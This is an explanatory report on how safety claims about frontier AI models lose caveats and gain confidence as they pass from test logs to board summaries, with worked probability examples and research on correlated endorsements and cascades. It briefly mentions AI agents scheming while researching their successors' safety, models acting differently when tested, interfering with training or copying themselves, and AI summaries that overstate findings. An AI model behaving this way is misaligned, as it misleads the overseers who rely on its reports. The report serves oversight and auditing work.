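# Auditing Chains of Estimates and Endorsements in AI Safety Assessments

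## How a safety claim travels from test to decision

In an AI safety assessment, a developer, sometimes with outside experts, tries to find out whether an AI model is safe enough to release or use. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, much of this work is testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests produce many records, but the people who decide what happens to the model see hardly any of them. They have to act on a short statement, perhaps that the risk is very low.

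A chain of claims, in which each statement rests on earlier ones, connects the records to the final statement, called the top claim. At each link, an intermediary uses the statements it has received to produce a new one. The intermediary can be a person, a team, an organisation or, now, an AI system that drafts or reviews part of the assessment. The overseer is whoever must decide or judge on the basis of the top claim, such as a company's board, a regulator or a safety committee.

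Most of what passes along the chain is either an estimate or an endorsement. An estimate is a statement of how large, likely or capable something is, with or without a stated uncertainty ("the model completes 8% of the tasks"). An endorsement is a statement by one party that it accepts all or part of another party's claim ("we agree with the developer's conclusion").

A misstatement is any difference between what someone states at a link and what the inputs to that link support. It need not be intentional, and the statement need not be false. A writer who reports a doubtful finding as firm has made a misstatement even if the finding later proves correct, whereas accurately repeating a wrong figure from the inputs is not a misstatement.

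### The links of an assessment

Assessments differ between companies, and the order below is a simplification. Reviewers comment on drafts, and engineers go back and repeat tests.

**Test runs.** Engineers give the model a set of tasks, usually with scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run commands, use tools and keep notes. They see more than anyone later in the process, including full transcripts of each attempt, crashes, near misses and odd behaviour. They pass on files of results and a description of the set-up, but tend to leave out many details, such as the time limit for each attempt, the number of attempts and the quality of the scaffolding. These details matter because a model that fails a task in two hours with poor tools may complete it in ten hours with better ones. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems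 from October 2023 to February 2025 and found that only some described the scaffolding in detail.

**Scoring.** A person, a script or another AI model marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, or gives it a grade, and someone then averages the results. The scorer may see the whole transcript or only the final answer. The people who use the average next often don't get the rule for scoring doubtful cases, and a broken run can look exactly like a failed one.

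**Interpretation.** Members of the developer's safety team compare the score with a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Companies set these thresholds in safety policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold normally concerns what the model could do in the world, while a score concerns what it did on a list of tasks, so somebody has to argue from the score to the threshold. The team sees scores and perhaps a sample of transcripts, then passes on a judgement that the model is above or below the threshold. It can easily reduce the argument for that judgement to a phrase or leave it out. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 gave at least some justification for the methods and some account of their limits, but only 12 stated any of the assumptions behind the evaluation.

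**The published document.** Writers at the developer assemble the judgements into a system card, a document published with the model that reports its tests and safety findings to outsiders. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to the model card, a short guide to what a model is for and how to use it responsibly, which dates from 2018. Meta later widened the idea from the model to the system around it. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work for the software company Red Hat and propose their own format, OpenAI's cards cover capabilities and limits, safety tests from before and after release, and evaluations by outside groups. Anthropic's cards report the tests that go with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and extensive red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers share no standard for the cards' content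 or layout.

Risk reports and safety cases serve a similar purpose to system cards. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much risk its models and practices pose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer of a safety case has to show which evidence supports which conclusion, whereas a system card can list results and leave the reader to connect them. The writers of all three see mainly what the test teams send them, and they leave out what is too long, too technical or too sensitive to print. How much they leave out varies a good deal, even within one company. Staufer and colleagues scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine items of context, and the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

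In internal review, colleagues who did not run the tests read the draft and question it. They can ask for the transcripts, but with a deadline and a long document to read, they may not. They pass on an endorsement, sometimes with conditions. Nobody outside learns which sections they checked closely, or which objections the writers settled by changing a word.

**Outside review.** Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may run their own tests, which add new evidence and start a second branch of the chain. Or they may only read and comment on what the developer sends, which adds an endorsement but no new evidence. A reader needs to know which of these happened, whether the reviewers tested the model with its safeguards on or off, whether they could look at its internal workings, and how many days they had. Only 7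 of the 20 reports in the *Audit Cards* sample gave any information about access and resources, and none gave a full account.

The final summary is a paragraph for the board, a briefing for a regulator or a post for the public. Its writer usually works from the published document and the reviewers' conclusions, and includes the top claim and perhaps one reason for it. Staufer and colleagues recommend that a summary for non-technical readers cover how the evaluation was done as well as what it found, which would keep some of the claim's conditions.

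### One sentence, seven links

Suppose a developer sets its threshold for network intrusion at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its staff treat a score of 20% on a set of 40 tasks as a warning sign. The developer, figures and wording are invented.

| Link | Statement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | "With two hours per task, the model completed 3 of 40 tasks. In 6 others the test software crashed." | |
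| Scoring | "With two hours per task, the model completed 3 of 40 tasks (7.5%)." | Crashes now count as failures. |
| Interpretation | "At 7.5% the model is well below our 20% warning sign, so it probably does not reach the threshold." | The time limit has gone. |
| System card | "Our tests indicate that the model does not reach the threshold for network intrusion." | The figure and the word "probably" have gone. |
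| Internal review | "We have read this section and agree with its conclusion." | A second party accepts the claim, having read the draft. |
| Outside review | "On the evidence the developer shared with us, its conclusion is reasonable." | A third party accepts the claim, on a condition. |
| Board summary | "Internal and outside experts have confirmed that the model poses a very low risk of network intrusion." | The condition has gone, "reasonable" has become "confirmed", and a threshold not reached has become a very low risk. |

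The board now believes something that the engineers' log does not support, even though nobody lied and every writer could defend the sentence they wrote. The software crashed on 6 of the 40 tasks. If the model would have completed all 6, its score would have been 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, which is above the warning sign. That is unlikely, since the model completed only 3 of the 34 tasks that ran properly. But if the software tended to crash on long attempts, the lost attempts may be the ones in which the model got furthest. An engineer reading the log could investigate this, but a board member reading the summary would not know there was anything to investigate.

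The last step also moves from whether a model reaches a threshold, which concerns its ability, to how much risk it poses. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and which safeguards limit them, and none of the 40 tasks measured these factors.

The two reviewers, by contrast, wrote accurate sentences, but their endorsements can mislead the board. The developer, the internal reviewers and the outside reviewers all depend on the same 40 tasks and on the assumption that 20% is the right place for a warning sign, yet to the board they appear to have reached the same view separately. The tasks and the assumption are each a shared source, meaning evidence or an assumption on which several seemingly separate claims all depend. If the 20% mark is wrong, all three views fail, and the agreement between them gave no protection against that error.

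### Uncertainty absorption

The general pattern is much older than AI. In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. The idea became established in organisation theory, and Niklas Luhmann's *Organization and Decision* has a chapter on it. A US Senate committee that examined the pre-war intelligence on Iraq used "layering" for a similar pattern, in which analysts build new assessments on old ones and lose the doubts attached to them.

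Absorption is not a fault in itself. A board doesn't have time to read every transcript, and test teams exist because their members can judge the evidence better than the board can. In the example, the step from "7.5%" to "probably does not reach the threshold" is ordinary absorption, and it is reasonable if 20% is a sensible cutoff. Dropping "probably" at the next link is a misstatement. Readers can easily confuse the two because in both cases they get a conclusion without the material needed to check it.

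A reader who cannot test a conclusion has to judge its source instead, and can sensibly ask whether the team is competent, who chose the reviewers and who paid them. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 published reports gave some detail about the evaluators' expertise, but only 3 described their background. Only 3 gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen or what they were paid, and that item had the lowest average score of the nine, at 0.15 out of 2. The scope of the evaluation scored 1.25 and its procedures 1.15. Readers could therefore usually find out roughly what the evaluators did, but it was much harder to find out how far to trust their judgement.

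These scores measure disclosure only. A report with a low score may describe excellent tests, and a developer that disclosed it had no review process and justified that choice would have earned full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 governance frameworks, including company policies and laws that rely on audits, and concluded that most offered little guidance on how to report an evaluation, so evaluators who left out the context were mostly not breaking any rule.

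### Fraud, faulty tests and cascades

Fraud and other problems can also mislead an overseer, but they call for different remedies. If a manager deletes bad results, one party has knowingly made a false statement, and an investigator who finds the deletion has found the problem. An investigator would find no such act in the intrusion example. But companies have a strong interest in favourable results, which can bias many small choices of wording in the same direction without anyone deciding to deceive.

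An error can also come from a single faulty test, as when a bug in the scoring script marks correct answers as wrong. The score is then false, even if everyone after the scorer reports it carefully. Fixing the script and rerunning the test corrects the rest of the chain. The six crashes were also a defect in the test, but the engineers knew about them and wrote them down. The misstatement arose because that information did not reach the next reader.

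The last of these problems has a similar name and is easier to confuse with a chain of claims. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to describe how the components of a deployed AI system affect one another through their inputs and outputs, so that effects build up. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside service analyses the material and classifies it as a crisis, the company's server receives a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's passing stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, although each component may have worked as its maker intended.

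A cascade does resemble a chain of claims. Neumann and Singh stress that model providers, application developers and users each control some of the components and normally see only those, so typically nobody can observe the whole. They treat this as a "stakeholder cascade" alongside the technical one. But a cascade passes along data, instructions and settings, which change how the system behaves, while a chain of claims passes along statements about that behaviour. A cascade can do harm when nobody has made any claim about safety, and a chain of claims can mislead a board about a system that works well. An auditor looking for a cascade follows data from component to component, while an auditor looking for misstatements compares each sentence with the sentences and records behind it.

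Both problems can occur in one assessment. According to Neumann and Singh, audits mostly examine either the underlying model by itself or the finished application from the outside, and tend to miss what happens between components. If engineers test only the model, and a summary several links later calls the product safe, the summary contains a misstatement, because nobody tested the product. That misstatement may well hide a cascade from the overseer.

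## How small misstatements combine

A chain of claims drifts further from its evidence when it contains more or larger misstatements, and above all when they err in the same direction. When claims are made in series, each writer starts from the previous writer's statement, so the changes build up. When several parties endorse the same claim in parallel, the overseer may count one piece of evidence many times.

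### Six links in series

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer has promised to add safeguards if the probability is 20% or more. The estimate is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. This is because a misstatement of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same number whatever their starting value. A probability of 30% gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

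The estimate now passes through six links, and at each one the writer lowers the odds by 15%. A writer can do this without altering a figure, for example by leaving out a near miss or choosing the milder of two adjectives.

| Links passed | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 14% |

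The largest single step is just over three percentage points, which a reviewer could easily let pass as a difference of judgement. By the fourth link the estimate has fallen below 20%, and by the end it is 14%. The developer adds no safeguards, although the evidence warranted them.

If each writer is instead equally likely to shade the odds down or up by the same factor, six writers can produce 64 equally likely patterns. In 20 of them, the shadings cancel and the estimate is still 30%. In another 30, four writers shade one way and two the other, and the estimate ends at 24% or 37%. The range within one standard deviation of the true value is 22% to 39%, and the estimate usually falls inside it. But in 7 of the 64 patterns, at least five writers shade downwards and the estimate drops below 20%, so the developer would wrongly hold back about one time in nine.

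Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each shading becomes a step of some length s. If all n steps go the same way, the total error is n times s. If the steps are independent and equally likely to go either way, their variances add up to n times s², so the typical total error is s times the square root of n. For six links, the error is 6 steps in the first case and typically about 2.4 in the second. For a hundred links, it is 100 steps and typically 10.

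Real writers probably err at random and also lean slightly in one direction, for instance because they all work for the company that wants to release the model. The total lean grows with n and the total random error with the square root of n, so the lean dominates in a long enough chain. If the lean at each link is a third as large as the typical random error there, the total lean overtakes the total random error after nine links. Yet the lean is hard to detect by checking links one at a time, because the random error at each link is typically three times as large.

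### Words and cut-offs

Writers often report estimates in words instead of numbers. Suppose the developer calls any probability below 20% "low" and anything from 20% to 50% "moderate". In the table, the estimate is "moderate" after three links and "low" after four. The fourth writer lowered the number by less than three percentage points, but that changed both the word and the decision.

The next reader sees only the word and must guess the number behind it. Someone who hears "low" and knows that it covers everything under 20% might reasonably assume 10%. Going from 18% to 10% roughly halves the odds, about as much as four further shadings of 15% would, even though everyone has repeated the same word. A writer who assumes 10% and shades it once more may well write "very low".

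Rounding estimates to words can also stop a drift. If an estimate sits in the middle of a band, several small shadings leave the word unchanged, and the next reader never learns of them. A steady slide therefore shows up as long stretches without change and an occasional jump. Cut-offs for decisions work in the same way. With a cut-off of 20%, six shadings that each lower the odds by 15% reverse the decision for every true probability from 20% to just under 40%. If the true probability is 60%, the same shadings lower it to 36%, which is a large misstatement but doesn't change the decision. Whether a misstatement matters thus depends on both its size and how close the estimate is to the cut-off. Financial auditors treat this question under the name of materiality.

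### Compounded conservatism

Errors can lean towards caution too. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, looked at how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cancer risk from chemicals. Its staff first estimated how much of a substance entered the environment, then how much of it reached people, and finally how much cancer a given dose would cause. At each stage they filled gaps with assumptions, usually the ones that gave the higher risk. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They assumed that the most exposed person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To convert doses from mice to people, they used surface area instead of weight, which raised the risk estimate about 13-fold. Studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.

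Each cautious choice looks prudent by itself, but the caution compounds when the stages are multiplied together. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate comes out 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe an assessment of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried only two values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. Officials deciding on regulation usually received only the upper bound, rarely the range or the most likely figure. Most knew that the figure was cautious, but far fewer knew how many cautious choices had gone into it.

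Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that overstating risks distorts comparisons between them, even though it can look like the safer mistake. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on these figures will control the wrong chemical. An AI developer could make the same mistake by combining several cautious assumptions in its biological tests while using best estimates in its cyber tests.

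*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the effect in percentiles. If an assessor sets every input at a high percentile of its range, the resulting risk estimate lies at an even higher percentile. The gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. As with errors in series, the cautious adjustments all point the same way, so their total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the uncertainty in the product grows only with the square root of that number. For example, if six independent inputs are equally uncertain and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and the assessor sets each at only its 75th percentile, the product lies at the 95th. If six people instead each choose a figure at the 25th percentile, the combined estimate lies at the 5th, and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is higher.

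Critics sometimes overstate this effect. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, disputed a calculation that put the chance of underestimating a risk at about 1 in 3 million. The calculation assumed that all five cautious components would have to be too low at once, but one component can be low enough to outweigh the other four. For three lognormal inputs set at their 95th percentiles, multiplying the chances that each is too low gives 1 in 8,000, but the true chance of an underestimate is about 1 in 500.

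Finkel also pointed out that when uncertainty is very wide, a figure that looks extreme may be close to the average. Suppose the best estimate is one death a year, with a 20% chance that the truth is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The average is 2.62, well above the best estimate, because the high possibility raises the average much more than the low one lowers it.

He also argues that EPA assessors' caution in the steps they included may have made up for the steps they skipped. They generally ignored differences in how susceptible people are to cancer, and until shortly before he wrote they tended to ignore indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals from hot water in the shower. His argument seems a fair defence of the totals but not of the method, because nobody can tell from the final figure whether the two errors cancel.

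The effect of compounding caution therefore has to be worked out case by case. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, did this for five published simulations. She measured the ratio of the cautious estimate to the matching percentile of the simulated risk, and where the estimate fell in the simulated range. The caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less notably in others. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) argues that the methods in EPA's guidance for cleaning up toxic waste sites led to far stricter clean-ups than the agency's own policy required. Under that policy, no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the agency's goal.

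Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that assessors report the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by how likely each is. If a risk is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability, the expected value is about 2 in 100,000. Officials can then be openly cautious when they decide how much risk to accept. In the six-link example, the developer has already done this by setting its rule at 20% instead of, say, 50%. Finkel, however, saw no workable way to keep value judgements out of the assessment itself.

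### Ten endorsements, fewer than two opinions

What a list of endorsements is worth depends on how far the parties would be wrong together.

Suppose n reviewers, all equally accurate, estimate the same risk, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. At r = 0, knowing one reviewer's error tells you nothing about another's, and at r = 1 all of them make the same error. The average of the n estimates is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

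effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from adding up variances. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the variance of their average is one reviewer's variance divided by n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of reviewers, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. For ten reviewers whose errors are correlated at 0.5, the effective number of independent reviewers is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

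| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number of independent reviewers approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reviewers provide less evidence than three independent ones. An overseer will rarely know r, because measuring it requires a record of the same reviewers' past errors. Agreement alone doesn't reveal r either, since good reviewers will agree about a true claim because it is true.

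Many endorsements are a plain yes or no, and a likelihood ratio suits these better. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. Suppose an overseer begins with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous and receives ten reports, all favourable. Each report would be favourable with probability 0.9 if the model were safe and 0.3 if it were dangerous, so one favourable report has a ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply to 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049. The odds of danger then fall from 0.25 to 0.25/59,049, about 4 in a million.

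Now suppose that all ten reports share a source, perhaps the assumption that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a dangerous model is as likely to get favourable reports as a safe one. A safe model gets ten favourable reports with probability 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. A dangerous model gets them almost only when the assumption is false, so its probability is about a tenth of that, or 3.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 59,049 to about 10, and the probability of danger becomes 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the first answer.

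| Favourable reports | Probability of danger, reports independent | Probability of danger, shared assumption with a 10% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

The first few reports are useful whether or not they rest on the same assumption. After about the fifth, further reports that share the assumption add almost nothing, because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that the assumption fails. Even if that chance is only 1%, the ratio cannot exceed 100, and the probability of danger stays at about 0.25%.

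*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a case of this kind without quantifying it. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and concerns plans to have AI agents research the safety of their own successors. In the example, an agent writes ten research papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). All ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, so anyone who treats them as independent will conclude that scheming is unlikely when the true probability is much higher. The error comes from combining the papers, and it can occur even if each one states its own uncertainty correctly.

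Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons not to rely too heavily on a single figure for r. Groups of findings can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how each coin landed and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside would fail at once, even if the papers' past errors had looked unrelated.

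### Information cascades

The reviewers in the ten-report example shared a source from the start. Reviewers who begin with separate evidence can end up in a similar position if each sees the others' verdicts before giving their own. Economists call the result an information cascade, which is unrelated to the cascades between software components that Neumann and Singh describe. Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published the first models in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work.

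In the simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something, and both choices are equally likely to be right beforehand. Each person has a private hint that is right more than half the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their hints.

Ann goes first and follows her hint. If she adopts, Bob knows that her hint was favourable. If his own is favourable too, he adopts, and if it is unfavourable, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol, who is third, knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh an unfavourable hint of her own, so she adopts whatever her hint is. Dan, who is next, therefore learns nothing about her hint from her choice. He faces the same decision she did and also adopts, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, those choices would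 have cancelled, and Carol would have decided as though she were first.

Everyone in this story reasons correctly, but the outcome can still be poor. If hints are right 70% of the time, there is a 79% chance that Ann and Bob make the same choice and start a cascade immediately. About a quarter of all cascades settle on the wrong choice, so a line of a thousand people is right 75% of the time, only slightly better than one person alone. If people instead pooled their hints and went with the majority, a group of eleven would be right 92% of the time, and a very large group would be right almost always.

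Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that real people behave this way. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. In an experiment, financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

Reviewers of an AI system are in a similar position when they read the developer's conclusion first, and perhaps the internal review as well. A reviewer with a mild doubt may reason that two competent teams have already looked at the matter. That inference may even be right, but the doubt goes unrecorded and the next reader sees three endorsements. The model simplifies reviewing, since people in it can only adopt or reject, whereas a reviewer can write that a conclusion is "reasonable" and explain what worries them. Such explanations preserve much of the information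 that a verdict alone leaves out, as long as somebody passes them on.

A small amount of new public information can also overturn a cascade, because the cascade rests on the evidence of the first few people, however many join later. An overseer with one solid contrary result therefore has good reason to take it seriously, even against a long list of endorsements made one after another.

### Correlation neglect

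The people in these models know exactly how much weight each earlier choice deserves, but real readers often do not, even when somebody has explained it to them. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested this at the University of Bonn, mostly with students.

Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and messages from three computer intermediaries. The first intermediary reported the average of A and B, the second the average of A and C, and the third the average of A and D. The second group could use A's estimate to work out B, C and D, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers.

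In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These numbers average 9.88, because A's estimate of 12 is in all four messages and has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Guesses differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale from 0, for participants who corrected fully for the repetition, to 1, for those who ignored it. In the main experiment, the median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates, according to their appendix. Most people either corrected almost completely or hardly at all. The mistake cost those who saw the overlapping messages about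 €2.70 each, nearly half of what participants typically earned on top of the fixed fee.

Participants showed this neglect mainly because it did not occur to them to ask what the messages were based on. When the experimenters tripled the stakes, participants spent longer on the tasks but showed just as much neglect. In another variation, participants switched between tasks with separate estimates and tasks with overlapping messages, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they had. Neglect fell by 0.25 on the scale and most people answered correctly, even though the calculations were as hard as before, so the arithmetic had not been too difficult for them.

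The number of messages also mattered. With two computers and one intermediary, neglect disappeared, although in that version the intermediary's message was itself the right answer. When the experimenters kept the two computers but raised the number of intermediaries to three, neglect rose by about 0.34, even though there was no new information and the answer was no harder to calculate. This is perhaps the most worrying result for an overseer, because a longer list of endorsements can make it harder to notice that they are all based on the same tests.

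Correlation neglect gives a shared source too much weight, so beliefs move too far in whichever direction that source errs. An overseer who treats reports based on the same test as independent will be too confident in the model if the test was lenient and too alarmed if it was harsh.

Unlike the students in Bonn, members of a safety committee may have years of experience and can ask questions. But the students received a diagram of how their messages arose and had to pass a quiz on it before they could begin, whereas a board reading a summary may have no way to tell that two reviewers used the same data. Enke and Zimmermann also ran a test with real newspaper reports on economic forecasts, in which one research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and published its own as well. Readers' beliefs again suggested that they neglected the overlap. In an experimental market, prices were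 still wrong in the predicted direction, even though participants learned the true value after each round.

### When another link helps

An extra link improves a chain when the person at it goes back to the raw evidence and can change the estimate. In the six-link example, suppose that a reviewer after the third link reads the test records and puts the estimate back to 30%. The last three writers then shade it down to 21%, which is still enough to require safeguards. If the reviewer had read only the third writer's draft, they would have started from 21% and had no way to know that anything was missing. Imperfect checks can also be enough, since reviewers who removed only half of the shading at each link would also keep the final figure at 21%.

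Such a check works best near the end, because any drift after the check goes uncorrected. In the network-intrusion example, even the outside reviewers could have found the six crashes in the engineers' log.

When endorsements are in parallel, another one helps most if it could still be right when the others are wrong. Suppose the ten favourable reports rest on two assumptions instead of one, with five reports on each, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of failing. The probability of danger then falls from 2.4% to about 0.3%, with no additional reports. A second team might achieve this if it designs its own tasks, but not if it uses the developer's tasks and scoring rules.

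Testing the shared assumption can lower the probability of danger almost as much. If the model is dangerous despite ten favourable reports, the assumption has almost certainly failed. An eleventh report that depends on the same assumption would leave the probability of danger at 2.4%. If the assumption instead passes a test that would expose 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the probability drops to about 0.5%.

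To counter cascades, reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see anyone else's, which adds their private evidence to what the group knows. If they also attach their reasons, later reviewers can weigh those reasons instead of counting verdicts. In the model of Ann, Bob and Carol, this corresponds to seeing earlier people's hints instead of only their choices, which allows a long line of people to converge on the right answer.

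An overseer with little time might rely on a few key findings, which would also leave fewer correlations to worry about. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI agent select these findings, but point out that the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which ones matter most.

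## What is lost when findings are summarised

Statements in a chain drift furthest from the original finding when each writer shades them in the same direction. Most studies of how people and AI models shorten texts have found a consistent bias, usually towards broader and firmer statements. Much of this bias comes from small changes of wording that a fact-checker could easily approve.

### Six changes of wording

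All the sentences in this table are fictitious.

| Change | Before | After | How the writer could defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a caveat | "The model refused every harmful request, but we tested only in English." | "The model refused every harmful request in our tests." | It did, and the full report contains the caveat. |
| Widening the scope | "In 50 simulated customer-service chats, the model followed company policy." | "The model follows company policy." | Summaries normally leave out test conditions. |
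| Losing the denominator | "Reviewers read 40 of the 10,000 transcripts and found deceptive reasoning in 2." | "Reviewers found deceptive reasoning in only 2 transcripts." | The number is correct. |
| Turning missing evidence into a negative finding | "In 30 attempts, we found no evidence that the model copies itself to other computers." | "The model does not copy itself to other computers." | All the evidence points that way. |
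| Turning a range into a point | "The filter stops between 70% and 95% of attacks." | "The filter stops about 85% of attacks." | 85% lies well inside the range. |
| Turning a number into a word | "Our experts put the chance of a serious incident this year at 8%." | "Our experts consider a serious incident unlikely this year." | Most people would call 8% unlikely. |

Each defence is valid but incomplete. A board member who read the first version might have asked, for example, what happens when someone writes to the model in French, but the second version gives no reason to ask that.

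Leaving out the denominator hides more than any other omission in this table. Two transcripts in 40 is 5%. If the reviewers picked the 40 at random, the full set of 10,000 probably contains hundreds of similar cases, yet "only 2 transcripts" sounds like an almost clean record.

The value of a "no evidence" finding depends on how likely the test was to find something. If the model copied itself in 10% of attempts, testers would see no copying in 30 attempts only 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). If it did so in 2% of attempts, they would see none 55% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when n attempts produce no event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 10%. A reader can work this out from "did not copy itself in 30 attempts" but not from "does not copy itself".

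The filter lets through between 5% and 30% of attacks, a sixfold difference. A reader told only that it blocks 85% can work out that 15% get through, but can't tell that the true figure could be double that.

If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 20%, they can agree on a sentence without noticing that they disagree about the risk. Verbal estimates are also hard to combine. Suppose a company runs ten products and its experts consider a serious incident "unlikely" for each. If incidents are independent and "unlikely" means 1%, there is about a 10% chance of at least one incident. If it means 8%, the chance is about 57%.

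Readers can interpret a sentence differently even when it contains no probability word. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and AI language models interpret scientific conclusions, including generics, unquantified statements about a whole category ("children like sweets"). The models rated generics higher than either group of people did. An AI summariser and the person who reads its summary may therefore attach different weight to the same words.

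### How often AI models overstate

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten AI models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full-length clinical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee then checked whether each summary contained a generic claim, a present-tense result or a recommendation where the original was more restricted.

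A single sentence in a summary can change a finding in several ways. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, the researchers concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This omits the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and adds a claim of safety that is not in the researchers' concluding sentence.

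Across all the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high for a summary as for the abstract itself. Several newer models did much worse. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 46 to 87 of DeepSeek's summaries, 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's and 76 to 93 of LLaMA 3.3's, depending on the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the 20 originals to get their headline figure, that these three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

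The errors also broadened findings far more often than they narrowed them, so they will not cancel out over several links in a chain. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened the findings of 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

However, the measure is sensitive to small changes in wording. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as an overgeneralisation, though it would matter little to many readers. They judged summaries against the original text and did not assess whether the evidence might have justified the broader claim.

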